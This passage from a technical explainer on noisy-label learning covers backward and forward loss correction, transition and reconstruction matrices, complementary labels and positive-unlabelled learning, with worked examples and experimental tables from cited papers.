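An image labeled "deer" always shows a deer, while one labeled "horse" may show a deer or a horse. The mislabeling rates depend only on the true class, so a blurry deer is as likely to be labeled "horse" as a sharp one.

### The backward loss

Natarajan and colleagues' two conditions for binary labels extend to any number of classes. Let the vector ℓ hold the model's loss for each possible true class of a photograph, and the vector ℓ̃ the charge for each label the learner might observe. For every true class i, the charges have to average out to the right loss:

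Σ_j T_ij · ℓ̃_j = ℓ_i.

With c classes, these are c equations in c unknowns. In matrix form they read Tℓ̃ = ℓ, so the backward loss is

ℓ̃ = T⁻¹ ℓ.

Patrini and colleagues prove that this correction is unbiased if T is invertible. For a photograph whose true class is i, the expected corrected loss is entry i of T T⁻¹ ℓ, which is ℓ_i. Averaging over photographs and their true classes shows that the risk of ℓ̃ on corrupted data equals the risk of ℓ on clean data. As with two classes, the result requires the exact T but holds for any finite loss and any model class. It would also hold with a different matrix for each photograph, if the learner knew them all.

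For deer and horses at N = 0.6, inverting the matrix gives

- 2.5 · ℓ(deer) − 1.5 · ℓ(horse) for a photograph labelled "deer",
- ℓ(horse) for a photograph labelled "horse".

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a deer a probability of 0.8 for "deer" and 0.2 for "horse". The cross-entropy losses are 0.22 for the label "deer" and 1.61 for "horse", and the corrected losses are −1.86 and 1.61. The photograph is labelled "deer" with probability 0.4 and "horse" with probability 0.6, so the expected corrected loss is 0.4 × (−1.86) + 0.6 × 1.61 = 0.22, which equals the original loss on the true label.

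### The forward loss

The forward correction multiplies the model's vector of class probabilities, p, by the transpose of T and scores the result against the observed label ỹ. For cross-entropy the loss is

−ln Σ_i T_iỹ · p_i.

In the deer example, the prediction (0.8, 0.2) becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the label "deer" and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68 for the label "horse". The loss is 1.14 if the label is "deer" and 0.39 if it is "horse". The expected loss for a true deer is 0.69, compared with 0.22 on clean labels, because forward correction preserves the location of the minimum but not the value of the risk.

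Patrini and colleagues prove that the forward loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the original loss on clean data if T is invertible, the loss is "proper composite" and the network is expressive enough. A composite loss first turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, as cross-entropy does with the softmax function. They write "proper", but the proof needs a unique minimiser, so the loss has to be strictly proper.

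The argument has three steps. Write η for the true class probabilities of a photograph.

1. The noisy labels of that photograph have probabilities Tᵀη, by the law of total probability.
2. The forward loss is an ordinary strictly proper loss applied to the prediction Tᵀp, so its expected value on noisy labels is lowest only when Tᵀp = Tᵀη.
3. T is invertible, so this happens only when p = η.

If one model in the class outputs η for every photograph, that model has the lowest corrupted risk. It also has the lowest clean risk, because the original loss is proper too.

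Each condition matters. For example, forward correction can fail if the loss isn't proper. One such loss is 1 minus the probability of the observed label, a version of the absolute difference. Suppose a photograph is certainly a deer, but is labelled "deer" 40% of the time and "horse" 60%. If the model predicts "deer" with probability p, the expected forward loss is 1 − [0.4 × 0.4p + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4p)] = 0.4 + 0.08p. This is lowest at p = 0, so forward correction would teach the model to classify the deer as a horse. Backward correction with the same loss correctly gives p = 1.

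If cat and dog labels swap with probability exactly 0.5, T has no inverse, so backward correction is impossible. Forward correction still runs without an error message, but every way of dividing the probability between "cat" and "dog" gives the same loss, so the model's choice between them is arbitrary.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) cites both theorems in a proof and concludes that the forward and backward corrected losses both equal the clean loss in expectation, but this is true only of the backward loss.

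A learner who knows T can also train as usual and apply the inverse of Tᵀ to the network's output afterwards. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* that this recovers the true class with unlimited data if every input has one definite class. With limited data, the results may not be valid probabilities. If the network gives a photograph a 0.5 chance of the label "deer", the inversion returns 1.25 for "deer" and −0.25 for "horse". The forward loss avoids this because the network outputs clean probabilities directly and T acts on them afterwards.

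### A model that cannot fit the truth

The remaining condition is that the model class is well specified. In a small example where this fails, two equally likely inputs are positive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The model has a single parameter q and predicts q for the first input and 1 − q for the second. To match the true probabilities, it would need q = 0.9 and q = 0.4 at the same time.

On clean labels the average cross-entropy is

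−½ [0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q) + 0.6 ln(1 − q) + 0.4 ln q] = −½ [1.3 ln q + 0.7 ln(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 1.3/2 = 0.65.

If half of the positives flip to negative and the negatives stay unchanged, the observed positive rates are 0.45 and 0.30. The backward loss is 2ℓ(+) − ℓ(−) for an observed positive and ℓ(−) for an observed negative. For the first input, its average is 0.45 × [2ℓ(+) − ℓ(−)] + 0.55 × ℓ(−) = 0.9 ℓ(+) + 0.1 ℓ(−), which is the clean expression. The same holds for the second input, so backward correction also gives q = 0.65.

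Forward correction halves the predicted probabilities before scoring them. Up to constants, its average loss is

−½ [0.45 ln q + 0.55 ln(2 − q) + 0.30 ln(1 − q) + 0.70 ln(1 + q)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.45/q − 0.55/(2 − q) − 0.30/(1 − q) + 0.70/(1 + q) = 0, and the solution is q ≈ 0.612.

| Training on the noisy labels | q | Clean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction (same as clean labels) | 0.650 | 0.647 |
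| Forward correction | 0.612 | 0.651 |
| No correction | 0.575 | 0.659 |

These results already assume unlimited data, so more data would not change the forward-corrected answer. The damage here is small. Forward correction undoes about three quarters of the noise's effect, and all three models predict the same classes. As the flip rate rises toward 1, the forward-corrected answer drifts no further than q = 0.60. Misspecification can do more harm in other cases, such as the model limited to predictions of 0.35 and 0.85, which chose the wrong diagnosis. It is usually a minor concern for deep networks because they are flexible, but it matters for linear models and when a team retrains only the last layer of a large network.

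### The forward gradient

Training adjusts a network's scores step by step, so the gradient of the loss shows what each noisy label does to the model. Let z_k be the score for class k and let p be the softmax of the scores. Write m = Σ_i T_iỹ p_i for the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The softmax has the derivative ∂p_i/∂z_k = p_i (1[i = k] − p_k), where 1[i = k] is 1 if i equals k and 0 otherwise. Therefore

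∂m/∂z_k = T_kỹ p_k − p_k m.

The loss is −ln m, and its derivative is −1/m times this:

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − T_kỹ p_k / m.

The last term is the model's current estimate, by Bayes' rule, of the probability that the true class is k given the photograph and the observed label. Plain cross-entropy has the same form, except that this term is 1 for the observed label and 0 for every other class. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* and describe its effect as a softening of the gradient.

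Suppose the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.3 for "deer" and 0.7 for "horse", and the label is "horse". Deer get this label 60% of the time and horses always do, so the estimated probability of a deer given the label is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.70) = 0.205. The gradient for the deer score is 0.3 − 0.205 = 0.095, so training lowers the score less than it would with plain cross-entropy, where the gradient is 0.3. If the label is "deer", the photograph must show a deer, and the gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, the same as without correction.

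Gradient descent on the forward loss is the expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) in small steps. EM fits a model when some variable is hidden, here the true label. The expectation step computes the probability of each hidden value under the current model, and the maximisation step refits the model with those probabilities as soft targets. Cross-entropy against soft targets r has the gradient p − r with respect to the logits, where p is the model's predicted probabilities, so a gradient step on the forward loss is an expectation step followed by a single gradient step of the maximisation.

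Mnih and Hinton (2012), in *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data*, had already used the two-class form to train networks that find roads in aerial photographs. Their labels came from maps, which often leave out small roads. In one example, they assume that a map omits 5% of road pixels and marks 0.1% of other pixels as road. If the network is 99% sure that an unmarked pixel is road, the estimated probability of road given the label is still 0.83. The gradient lowering the network's logit is then 0.16, compared with 0.99 under plain cross-entropy. For a version that also allows for slightly misplaced roads, they explicitly describe the training step as a partial maximisation.

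Other researchers put T into the network as an extra layer and learn it together with the other parameters. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017) show in *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer* that this optimises the same likelihood as EM. Jiang, Silovsky and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Noise Modeling Network* for photographs with several labels each. They object to full EM because retraining the network at every round is too slow for large networks. If T is known and fixed, the extra layer is the forward correction.

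A drawback of the soft targets is that they depend on the model's own predictions. When a photograph is labeled "horse", the estimated probability of a deer (0.205 above) is always lower than the model's prediction (0.3), so every "horse" label, even a wrong one, pushes the prediction toward "horse". Only "deer" labels on similar photographs push it toward "deer". These labels don't correct a network that learns each photograph separately, and Feng and colleagues use this to explain why forward-corrected networks collapse in long training.

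With two classes, the forward gradient is the backward gradient times a weight between 0 and 1. If positives flip at rate a and negatives at rate b, p is the predicted probability of a positive and m the implied probability of an observed positive, the weight is

(1 − a − b)² · p(1 − p) / [m(1 − m)].

For the photograph above, the weight is 0.16 × 0.21/(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.32. Backward correction would push the deer score up with a force of 2.2 after the label "deer" and down with a force of 0.3 after "horse". Multiplying these forces by the weight gives 0.7 and 0.095. If the model's prediction is right, the weight is the share of a clean label's information about the score that remains after the noise.

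The weights also explain the one-parameter example. At q = 0.612 they are 0.28 for the first input and 0.38 for the second, so the second input counts for more than it would with clean labels and pulls q down from 0.65. In a well-specified model the weights don't move the optimum, because the average gradient is zero at every input when the prediction is correct.

### How inverting T magnifies variance

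The backward loss gives every input its full weight, but this increases variance. The condition number of T measures how severe the increase can be. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts depending on their direction, and the condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. If T shrinks vectors in some direction to a fifth of their length, T⁻¹ stretches vectors in that direction fivefold, including the random part of the loss.

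Since the rows of T sum to 1, a vector of equal losses passes through both T and T⁻¹ unchanged. Only the differences between the losses grow, and they grow by at most the condition number. With symmetric noise the growth is exact. The variance of the corrected loss is the variance of the plain loss on the same noisy labels, times the square of the condition number. For ten classes, or for two classes that swap, this gives:

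| Noise | Smallest stretch | Condition number | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, symmetric, 20% wrong | 0.78 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten classes, symmetric, 50% wrong | 0.44 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Ten classes, symmetric, 80% wrong | 0.11 | 9 | 81 |
| Two classes, 40% or 60% swapped | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |

For two classes, this is 1/(1 − a − b)². *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) uses the same quantity to compare keeping all the labels from several annotators with merging them into one label per example. The more merging lowers the flip rates, the harder it is for separate labels to give the lower variance.

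If cat and dog labels are swapped 60% of the time, the variance multiplier is 25. The backward-corrected loss is 3ℓ(dog) − 2ℓ(cat) for the label "cat" and 3ℓ(cat) − 2ℓ(dog) for the label "dog". When a photograph has a 90% chance of being a cat and the model correctly predicts 0.9, backward correction pushes the cat score down by 2.9 after the label "cat" and up by 2.1 after the label "dog". Under forward correction the pushes are 0.043 and 0.031. Both pairs average to zero because the prediction is correct, but the backward pushes are 68 times as large. The useful part of the gradient also shrinks under forward correction. If the model predicted 0.5 for this photograph, the average push toward "cat" would be 0.4 under backward correction and 0.016 under forward correction, and the noise would shrink by the same factor of 25. Forward correction helps by giving little weight to photographs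 on which the model is already confident, where noisy labels add the least information.

Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing a badly conditioned T with the identity matrix before inverting it. If cats and dogs swap 40% of the time, replacing T with 0.8T + 0.2I lowers the condition number from 5 to 2.8. This biases the corrected loss, which then averages 0.78 times the loss for the true class plus 0.22 times the loss for the other one, as if 22% of the labels were still wrong. Mixing can also fail when classes swap more than half the time. At 60%, mixing in one sixth of the identity gives a matrix whose four entries are all 0.5, which has no inverse.

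### The 2017 experiments

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on four datasets whose labels they had corrupted themselves, so they could give the exact T to the loss. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they changed labels from 2 to 7, 3 to 8 and 7 to 1, and swapped 5 and 6. On IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, they flipped labels in one direction 5% of the time and in the other with probability N. On CIFAR-10, they used the animal and vehicle confusions described above. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in groups of five, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, and they changed labels to the next class in the same group. They also tried symmetric noise on every dataset.

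The experiments used a small fully connected network for MNIST, an averaging-style network on word embeddings and a recurrent network (an LSTM) for the reviews, and residual networks (ResNets) of 14, 32 and 44 layers for the photographs. The table gives test accuracy on true labels, in percent, without correction, then with the backward and forward losses. "Mild" and "heavy" refer to class-dependent noise, with N = 0.2 and 0.6 for images and 0.1 and 0.4 for reviews. Symmetric noise is at the mild level.

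| Dataset and network | No added noise | Symmetric | Mild | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 / 97.9 / 97.9 | 96.9 / 96.3 / 97.3 | 97.5 / 96.6 / 97.7 | 53.0 / 93.0 / 97.3 |
| IMDB, embedding | 86.7 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 84.6 / 85.3 / 85.3 | 85.0 / 85.7 / 85.9 | 58.1 / 82.1 / 80.9 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.8 / 87.6 / 87.5 | 85.2 / 84.3 / 85.0 | 86.8 / 86.7 / 87.0 | 71.4 / 83.6 / 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 87.8 / 87.6 / 87.8 | 83.7 / 81.5 / 85.6 | 85.0 / 83.8 / 86.3 | 57.6 / 75.2 / 84.5 |
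| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 90.1 / 90.1 / 91.2 | 86.6 / 83.0 / 87.7 | 89.0 / 84.4 / 89.9 | 53.6 / 74.3 / 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 68.5 / 68.5 / 68.8 | 57.9 / 55.1 / 64.0 | 63.5 / 53.8 / 68.1 | 17.1 / 36.8 / 68.4 |

The MNIST and IMDB figures are averages of five runs. Each CIFAR figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so mean little. They repeated all the experiments with T estimated from the outputs of a network trained on the noisy labels, and also used a large set of clothing photographs with natural label errors.

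Correction matters most under heavy noise. When 60% of deer are labeled "horse", a network that learns the noisy labels well classifies deer as horses. Five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST are corrupted this way, so such a network should score about 50%, and the uncorrected ones scored 53% to 58%. At 20% noise, the correct label is still the most common one for a clear photograph, and Hou and colleagues prove that ordinary training then finds the right class if data are unlimited. Under mild noise, correction helps mostly when data are limited or photographs are ambiguous.

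The heavy-noise results also depend on information that only T supplies. Swapping cat and dog labels 60% of the time produces exactly the same data as swapping them 40% of the time with the class names exchanged, so no method can tell the two cases apart from noisy labels alone. Patrini and colleagues compared their losses with five others that don't use T. On the 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, the best of these reached 61.8%, against 87.6% for forward correction. Much of that gap comes from being given T. The heavy noise on IMDB is a better test of the method because the labels are still right more often than wrong. On the embedding network, the best of the five losses without T reached 72.9%, against 80.9% for forward and 82.1% for backward correction.

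The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how hard a known noise process is to correct. On CIFAR-100, forward correction did better with 60% of labels wrong (68.4%) than with 20% wrong (64.0%). The 60% noise is far more predictable. An image labelled "otter" can only be an otter or a member of the class before it in the group, which adds 0.97 bits of uncertainty per label. The 20% noise is symmetric, so the image's true class could be any of the 100, which adds 2.05 bits.

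### Why backward correction lagged

Under symmetric and mild noise, backward correction was worse than no correction in ten of twelve comparisons, and forward correction was better than none in eleven. Both have the right minimiser for a flexible network with unlimited data, so the gap has to come from training on finite samples. In slides for a 2017 talk, Patrini and colleagues call the forward loss "easier to optimize". Their paper suggests two possible causes, which are that the entries of T⁻¹ can differ by orders of magnitude and that there is a drastic change in the loss, especially in its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature).

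Neither cause fits the mild-noise results well. At N = 0.2 the CIFAR-10 matrix has a condition number of only about 1.7, and inverting it produces no large coefficients. The curvature explanation conflicts with another theorem in the same paper, which states that backward correction leaves the Hessian unchanged in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). As in the two-class case, where the correction only added a linear term to the logistic loss, T⁻¹ changes only the part of cross-entropy that is linear in the scores, and that part has no curvature. The Hessian is therefore exactly unchanged with respect to the scores or the weights of any single layer. It can change with respect to all weights together, because the scores of a deep network contain products of weights from different layers, but a drastic change in curvature is still an unlikely cause.

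A better candidate explanation is that the backward loss has no lower bound. With symmetric noise at 20% in ten classes, it is 1.257 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.029 times the loss for each of the other nine. As the network becomes more confident in the observed label, right or wrong, the backward loss falls by about 0.26 for every extra point of score, without limit. The forward loss for the same label can never fall below −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so a network that has already fitted a label gains almost nothing by fitting it harder. *SIGUA* (2018) attributes overfitting under backward correction to these negative risks and describes a non-negative version, but warns that it may not perform optimally. Feng and colleagues leave backward correction out of their main analysis for the same reason. Patrini and colleagues did not measure how far the training loss fell, so this explanation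 remains an inference. It fits their results, in which backward correction fell furthest behind on the deep networks for photographs and came out ahead on the small embedding network for film reviews.

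## Labels that exclude a class or list several candidates

So far, every observed label has named a class, though sometimes the wrong one. Other labels are correct but incomplete. A volunteer who can't name the bird in a photograph may be sure that it isn't a penguin, or may narrow it down to three kinds of gull. A hospital may have records of people with a confirmed illness and of many untested people.

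A transition matrix T can describe such labels if it has a column for everything an annotator might write down. Van Rooyen and Williamson work through a model with three classes, in which the annotator lists the true class and also adds each wrong class with probability σ. For σ = 0.2 the matrix is:

| | cat | dog | horse | cat or dog | cat or horse | dog or horse | any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
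| Truly cat | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Truly dog | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Truly horse | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

This matrix isn't square, so it has no inverse and the backward formula ℓ̃ = T⁻¹ℓ doesn't apply. We can still require the corrected losses to average to the right loss for each true class, but this gives three equations in seven unknowns, so there are many solutions instead of one.

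### When a correction exists

A reconstruction matrix R is any matrix with TR equal to the identity. It has one row per observed label and one column per true class. The corrected loss ℓ̃ = Rℓ is unbiased for any model class, by the same argument as for T⁻¹. When T is square, R is T⁻¹.

For the matrix above, one valid R gives these charges:

- the ordinary loss, if the label names a single class,
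- 1.083 · [ℓ(cat) + ℓ(dog)] − 1.167 · ℓ(horse) for "cat or dog", and likewise for the other pairs,
- the average of the three losses for "any of the three".

For a photograph of a cat, the total weight on ℓ(cat) is 0.64 + 2 × 0.16 × 1.083 + 0.04/3 = 1, and the total weight on ℓ(dog) is 0.16 × 1.083 − 0.16 × 1.167 + 0.04/3 = 0.

Van Rooyen and Williamson call a noise kernel reconstructible if such an R exists. A matrix T is reconstructible when it has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. They prove that the loss then transfers for every clean distribution.

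The condition is also necessary if the correction must work for every loss. Suppose T doesn't have full row rank. Then some weighted sum of its rows is zero, with weights that aren't all zero. Because every row of T adds up to 1, the weights add up to zero. The positive weights describe one mixture of classes and the negative weights another, and the two mixtures produce the same distribution of observed labels. A corrected loss depends only on the prediction and the observed label, so for any prediction it has the same average on both mixtures, while the clean loss generally has different averages.

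The simplest example is an annotator who writes "pet" for both cats and dogs. A collection of 90 cats and 10 dogs then gets the same labels as one of 10 cats and 90 dogs. A model that always answers "cat" is wrong 10% of the time on the first and 90% on the second, so no correction can recover its error rate from the labels alone. The learner can still correct any loss that treats cats and dogs alike, such as one that only measures whether the model separates pets from horses. Forward correction runs on these labels, but it leaves the model's split of probability between cat and dog arbitrary, as it does when cat and dog labels are swapped half the time.

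A few specific labels are enough to fix this. If the annotator writes "cat" or "dog" for one pet in twenty and "pet" for the rest, T has full row rank again. One valid correction assigns "pet" the average of ℓ(cat) and ℓ(dog), and assigns "cat" the loss 10.5 · ℓ(cat) − 9.5 · ℓ(dog). The weights are large because so few labels are specific.

Van Rooyen and Williamson prefer an R whose rows each sum to 1, and they show that one always exists when the kernel is reconstructible. With such an R, as with T⁻¹, the correction changes only the part of cross-entropy that is linear in the scores, so the corrected loss stays convex.

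They also conclude that a wrong σ does no harm when annotators add spurious candidates as above, but their calculation covers only data with a true σ of 0. If the learner assumes σ = 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, the losses assigned above average 0.875 times the loss for the correct class plus 0.0625 times the loss for each of the other two, as if one label in eight were wrong.

### What an incomplete label costs

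Van Rooyen and Williamson measure difficulty by the ratio of the largest corrected loss to the largest clean loss, ignoring signs. The ratio comes from a bound on the model with the lowest training loss among N candidates. Its expected clean loss is at most the lowest clean loss among the candidates plus M · √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of examples and M is the largest corrected loss. If the ratio is 2, the learner needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee. For the zero-one loss and the corrections given so far (plus the one for excluded classes, derived below):

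| Labels | Ratio | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentices' diagnoses | 1.5 | 2.3 times |
| Candidate sets, σ = 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| One of three classes excluded | 2 | 4 times |
| One of ten classes excluded | 9 | 81 times |

The ratio can be misleading, since it is higher for candidate sets than for excluded classes, which suggests that candidate sets are harder, although 64% of them give the exact class. The ratio depends on the largest corrected loss, however rarely it occurs. Even at σ = 0, where every label is exact, the formula for candidate sets gives 2. The ratio also depends on the choice of R. Another valid R assigns a corrected loss of ℓ/0.64 to an exact label and zero to any other, which lowers the ratio to 1.6.

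There is also a limit on how well any method can do, which depends on the fraction of the difference between two clean distributions that survives in the observed labels. That fraction is one ninth when the label excludes one of ten classes. For problems where error shrinks like 1/√n, the learner then needs at least about 9 times as many examples, compared with 81 times in the table. Van Rooyen and Williamson say they don't know which of the two bounds is loose.

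A data buyer can use the ratio to choose the kind of label for which price times the squared ratio is lowest. By that rule, a label that excludes one of ten classes is worth buying only if it costs less than 1/81 as much as an exact label.

### Labels that exclude one class

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, proposed training on complementary labels, which name a class the example does not belong to. Asking a worker whether one randomly chosen class fits an example is faster than having them pick the right class from a long list. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one. They also suggested complementary labels for private survey questions, where people may be more willing to name an answer that doesn't apply to them than the one that does.

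Suppose there are three classes and the excluded class is equally likely to be either of the wrong ones. Then T has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else, and it is square and invertible. The corrected loss for "not class k" is

ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + ℓ(3) − 2 · ℓ(k).

When the classes are cat, dog and horse and each label excludes one wrong class, the corrected loss is the sum of the losses for all three classes minus twice the loss for the excluded class. If a cat is labeled "not dog" half the time and "not horse" half the time, its average corrected loss is the sum of the three losses minus ℓ(dog) and ℓ(horse), which leaves ℓ(cat). With K classes, the factor 2 becomes K − 1.

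The 2017 paper gave this correction only for losses with a symmetry that cross-entropy lacks (the loss for a score and the loss for its negative must add up to 1). *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) extends the formula to every loss.

Complementary labels work well when there are few classes. In the 2017 tests, linear models trained on up to 500 handwritten digits per class reached about 95% accuracy with three classes and 56% to 59% with ten. Complementary labels are most useful when combined with exact ones. On a ten-class set of handwritten digits with 54 exact and 488 complementary labels per class, a small network reached 43.7% accuracy with the exact labels alone, 28.5% with the complementary labels alone and 59.3% with both.

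*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) covers examples whose labels exclude several classes. Excluding several classes is the same as listing the remaining ones as candidates.

### One label per photograph

The correction for excluded classes has a serious problem with cross-entropy, because the corrected loss has no lower bound. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.495 for "cat", 0.495 for "dog" and 0.01 for "horse", and the label is "not horse". The losses for the three classes are 0.70, 0.70 and 4.61. The corrected loss is their sum minus twice the loss for "horse", or 6.01 − 9.21 = −3.2, even though the model rates "cat" and "dog" as equally likely. If the probability of "horse" drops to 0.0001, the corrected loss falls to −7.8, and it keeps falling as that probability approaches zero.

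If the photograph shows a cat, the label could equally have been "not dog", which has a corrected loss of 4.6. The average of −3.2 and 4.6 is 0.70, the clean loss, but the training set contains only one of the two labels.

In the 2018 paper, the average corrected loss of a linear model on MNIST fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at about the same point and then declined. With a small neural network, the loss went negative much sooner and accuracy dropped significantly.

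Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) isolated the cause in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* by training the same networks with the same corrected loss in two ways. In one, each image kept a single complementary label throughout, and the training loss went far below zero. In the other, they drew a new complementary label for each image on every pass, and the training loss fluctuated but did not stay negative. The persistent negative loss therefore comes from having one fixed label per image, not from the formula itself.

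With ten classes and the label "not class k", the gradient of the backward-corrected loss pushes the score for class k down with a force of 8 + p_k, where p_k is the model's probability for class k, and pushes every other score up with a force of 1 minus its probability. Averaged over the nine labels that a photograph could have had, the net downward force on each wrong class equals its probability, as it would under cross-entropy on the true label. But each photograph has only one label, so if the network can fit each photograph separately, nothing cancels the large downward force on class k. Under forward correction, the loss is −ln(1 − p_k) plus a constant, and the downward force on class k is just p_k, which shrinks to zero as the model learns to rule out that class.

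Chou and colleagues measured the gradients on CIFAR-10. The backward gradient varied about ten thousand times as much as the forward gradient, and its squared distance from the true gradient was a few hundred times as large. The squared distance somewhat favors the forward loss, because a gradient near zero would also score well. The backward gradient for a single label also pointed in a very different direction from the true one, which is stronger evidence against the backward loss.

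The order in which the loss is corrected and made smooth matters. The usual method replaces the zero-one loss with cross-entropy and then corrects for the labels. With K classes, correcting the zero-one loss first gives a loss of K − 1 if the model predicts the excluded class and 0 otherwise, which is never negative. The learner can then replace this loss with any smooth function that increases with p_k, the model's probability for the excluded class k, such as the forward loss.

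The backward correction is still useful for checking a finished model, because the model is then fixed and errors from individual labels average out. If a ten-class model predicts the excluded class for 2% of held-out photographs, its estimated error rate is 9 × 2% = 18%, with no exact labels needed. With 5,000 photographs, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for exact labels. Forward correction doesn't estimate the clean risk, so Ishida and colleagues recommend the backward loss for choosing settings even when the model is trained with another loss.

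### Positive examples and unlabelled ones

The hospital with confirmed patients and untested people has a similar problem. If it drew one sample of people and confirmed each ill person with a fixed probability c, this would be the case of flipped binary labels again, because ill people would be labeled "untested" with probability 1 − c and healthy people always would be. More often the two groups come from separate samples, so the number of confirmed patients depends on the hospital's records and not on how common the illness is. The learner then needs to know π, the share of ill people in the population.

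Untested people are a mixture of ill and healthy ones. Their average loss for the label "healthy" is therefore π times the average for ill people plus 1 − π times the average for healthy people. The confirmed patients give the average for ill people, and subtracting it leaves what healthy people contribute to the clean risk:

healthy part = (average of ℓ(−) over untested people) − π · (average of ℓ(−) over confirmed patients).

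Adding π times the average of ℓ(+) over confirmed patients gives an unbiased estimate of the whole clean risk. Du Plessis and colleagues developed this estimate in papers from 2014 and 2015.

Both averages come from finite samples, so their difference can be negative, although the true value can't be. For a fixed model this happens by chance, but training pushes the model toward negative values because they lower the loss. Suppose π is 0.3 and a flexible network learns to give each confirmed patient a 99% probability of illness and each untested person 1%. The average of ℓ(−) is 0.01 over the untested people and 4.61 over the patients, so the healthy part is 0.01 − 0.3 × 4.61 = −1.37. This is below the true value of 0 for a perfect model, yet the network is wrong about every ill person in the untested group.

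In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), Kiryo, Niu and colleagues replace the healthy part with zero whenever it is negative. When the healthy part of a small batch falls below a threshold, their training algorithm takes a step that raises it again, to undo some of the overfitting.

Preventing the estimate from going below zero makes it too high on average. For a fixed model, this bias is usually tiny. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, half the population is positive, and the learner has 1,000 positive and 60,000 unlabelled examples. If the true healthy part is 0.05, the bound on the bias is about 4 in a billion. If it is 0.01, the bound is 0.24, which guarantees almost nothing. A network that memorises its data moves towards the region where the bound is weak. The guarantee for trained models assumes that every model in the class has at least some minimum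 loss on negatives, which a very flexible network won't satisfy.

The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. Kiryo and colleagues trained networks on four datasets, using 1,000 labelled positives and treating the whole training set as unlabelled data. Networks trained with the unbiased estimate overfitted on all four, and the non-negative version fixed this. On three of the datasets, the non-negative version also had lower test risk than ordinary training with 1,000 positives and a few hundred negatives (about 270 on MNIST and 560 on CIFAR-10). On the fourth, the risk was similar. This is possible because unlabelled examples are plentiful. Their theory favours positive and unlabelled data when π/√(positives) + 1/√(unlabelled) is below (1 − π)/√(negatives).

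They also tested the method with values of π that were wrong by up to 20%. Underestimates hurt performance more than overestimates, and on CIFAR-10 a value 20% too high gave the best result. A larger π makes the healthy part become negative sooner, so the safeguard acts earlier. This suggests that the method still overfits a little at its default settings.

*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that both versions penalise mistakes on negative examples too little. The non-negative estimate is still a common starting point, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts it to data in which one class is much rarer.

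Ishida and colleagues carried the idea over to complementary labels in their 2018 paper. There the learner has no exact labels, so the part of the risk that belongs to each class can go negative separately. They either stop each part at zero or reverse the gradient when a part goes negative. Chou and colleagues compared both fixes with forward correction. Test accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset and network | Backward | Stopped at zero | Reversed gradient | Forward |
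|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 80.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters), small network | 54.3 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 54.6 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the plain backward loss did about as well as guessing. Both fixes help, and reversing the gradient helps more, but forward correction works much better on photographs.

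Small differences in this table mean little. Chou and colleagues also tested the loss −ln(1 − p_k), which differs from the forward loss only by a constant and so has the same gradient. It scored 76.4% on Kuzushiji-MNIST with the small network, 12 points above the forward loss. That gap must come from something other than the loss, such as the random starting point, the learning rate or numerical rounding. The 2018 paper reports the opposite order on CIFAR-10, with 36.8% for the reversed gradient and 30.8% for forward correction. The consistent finding in both papers is that the uncorrected backward loss performs poorly in flexible networks.

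### Combining backward and forward correction

In a 2025 journal article, Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro place both corrections in one family. A forward-backward loss uses two matrices, F and B. It passes the model's predicted probabilities p through F, scores the result with an ordinary loss φ, and recombines the scores with B:

ℓ̃ = B φ(Fᵀp).

Forward correction sets F to T and B to the identity, while backward correction sets B to R and F to the identity.

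They prove that the combined loss is strictly proper for the observed labels, so that its expected value is lowest only at the true class probabilities, if

- φ is strictly proper,
- F = TB,
- each row of F is a probability distribution, and F has full row rank.

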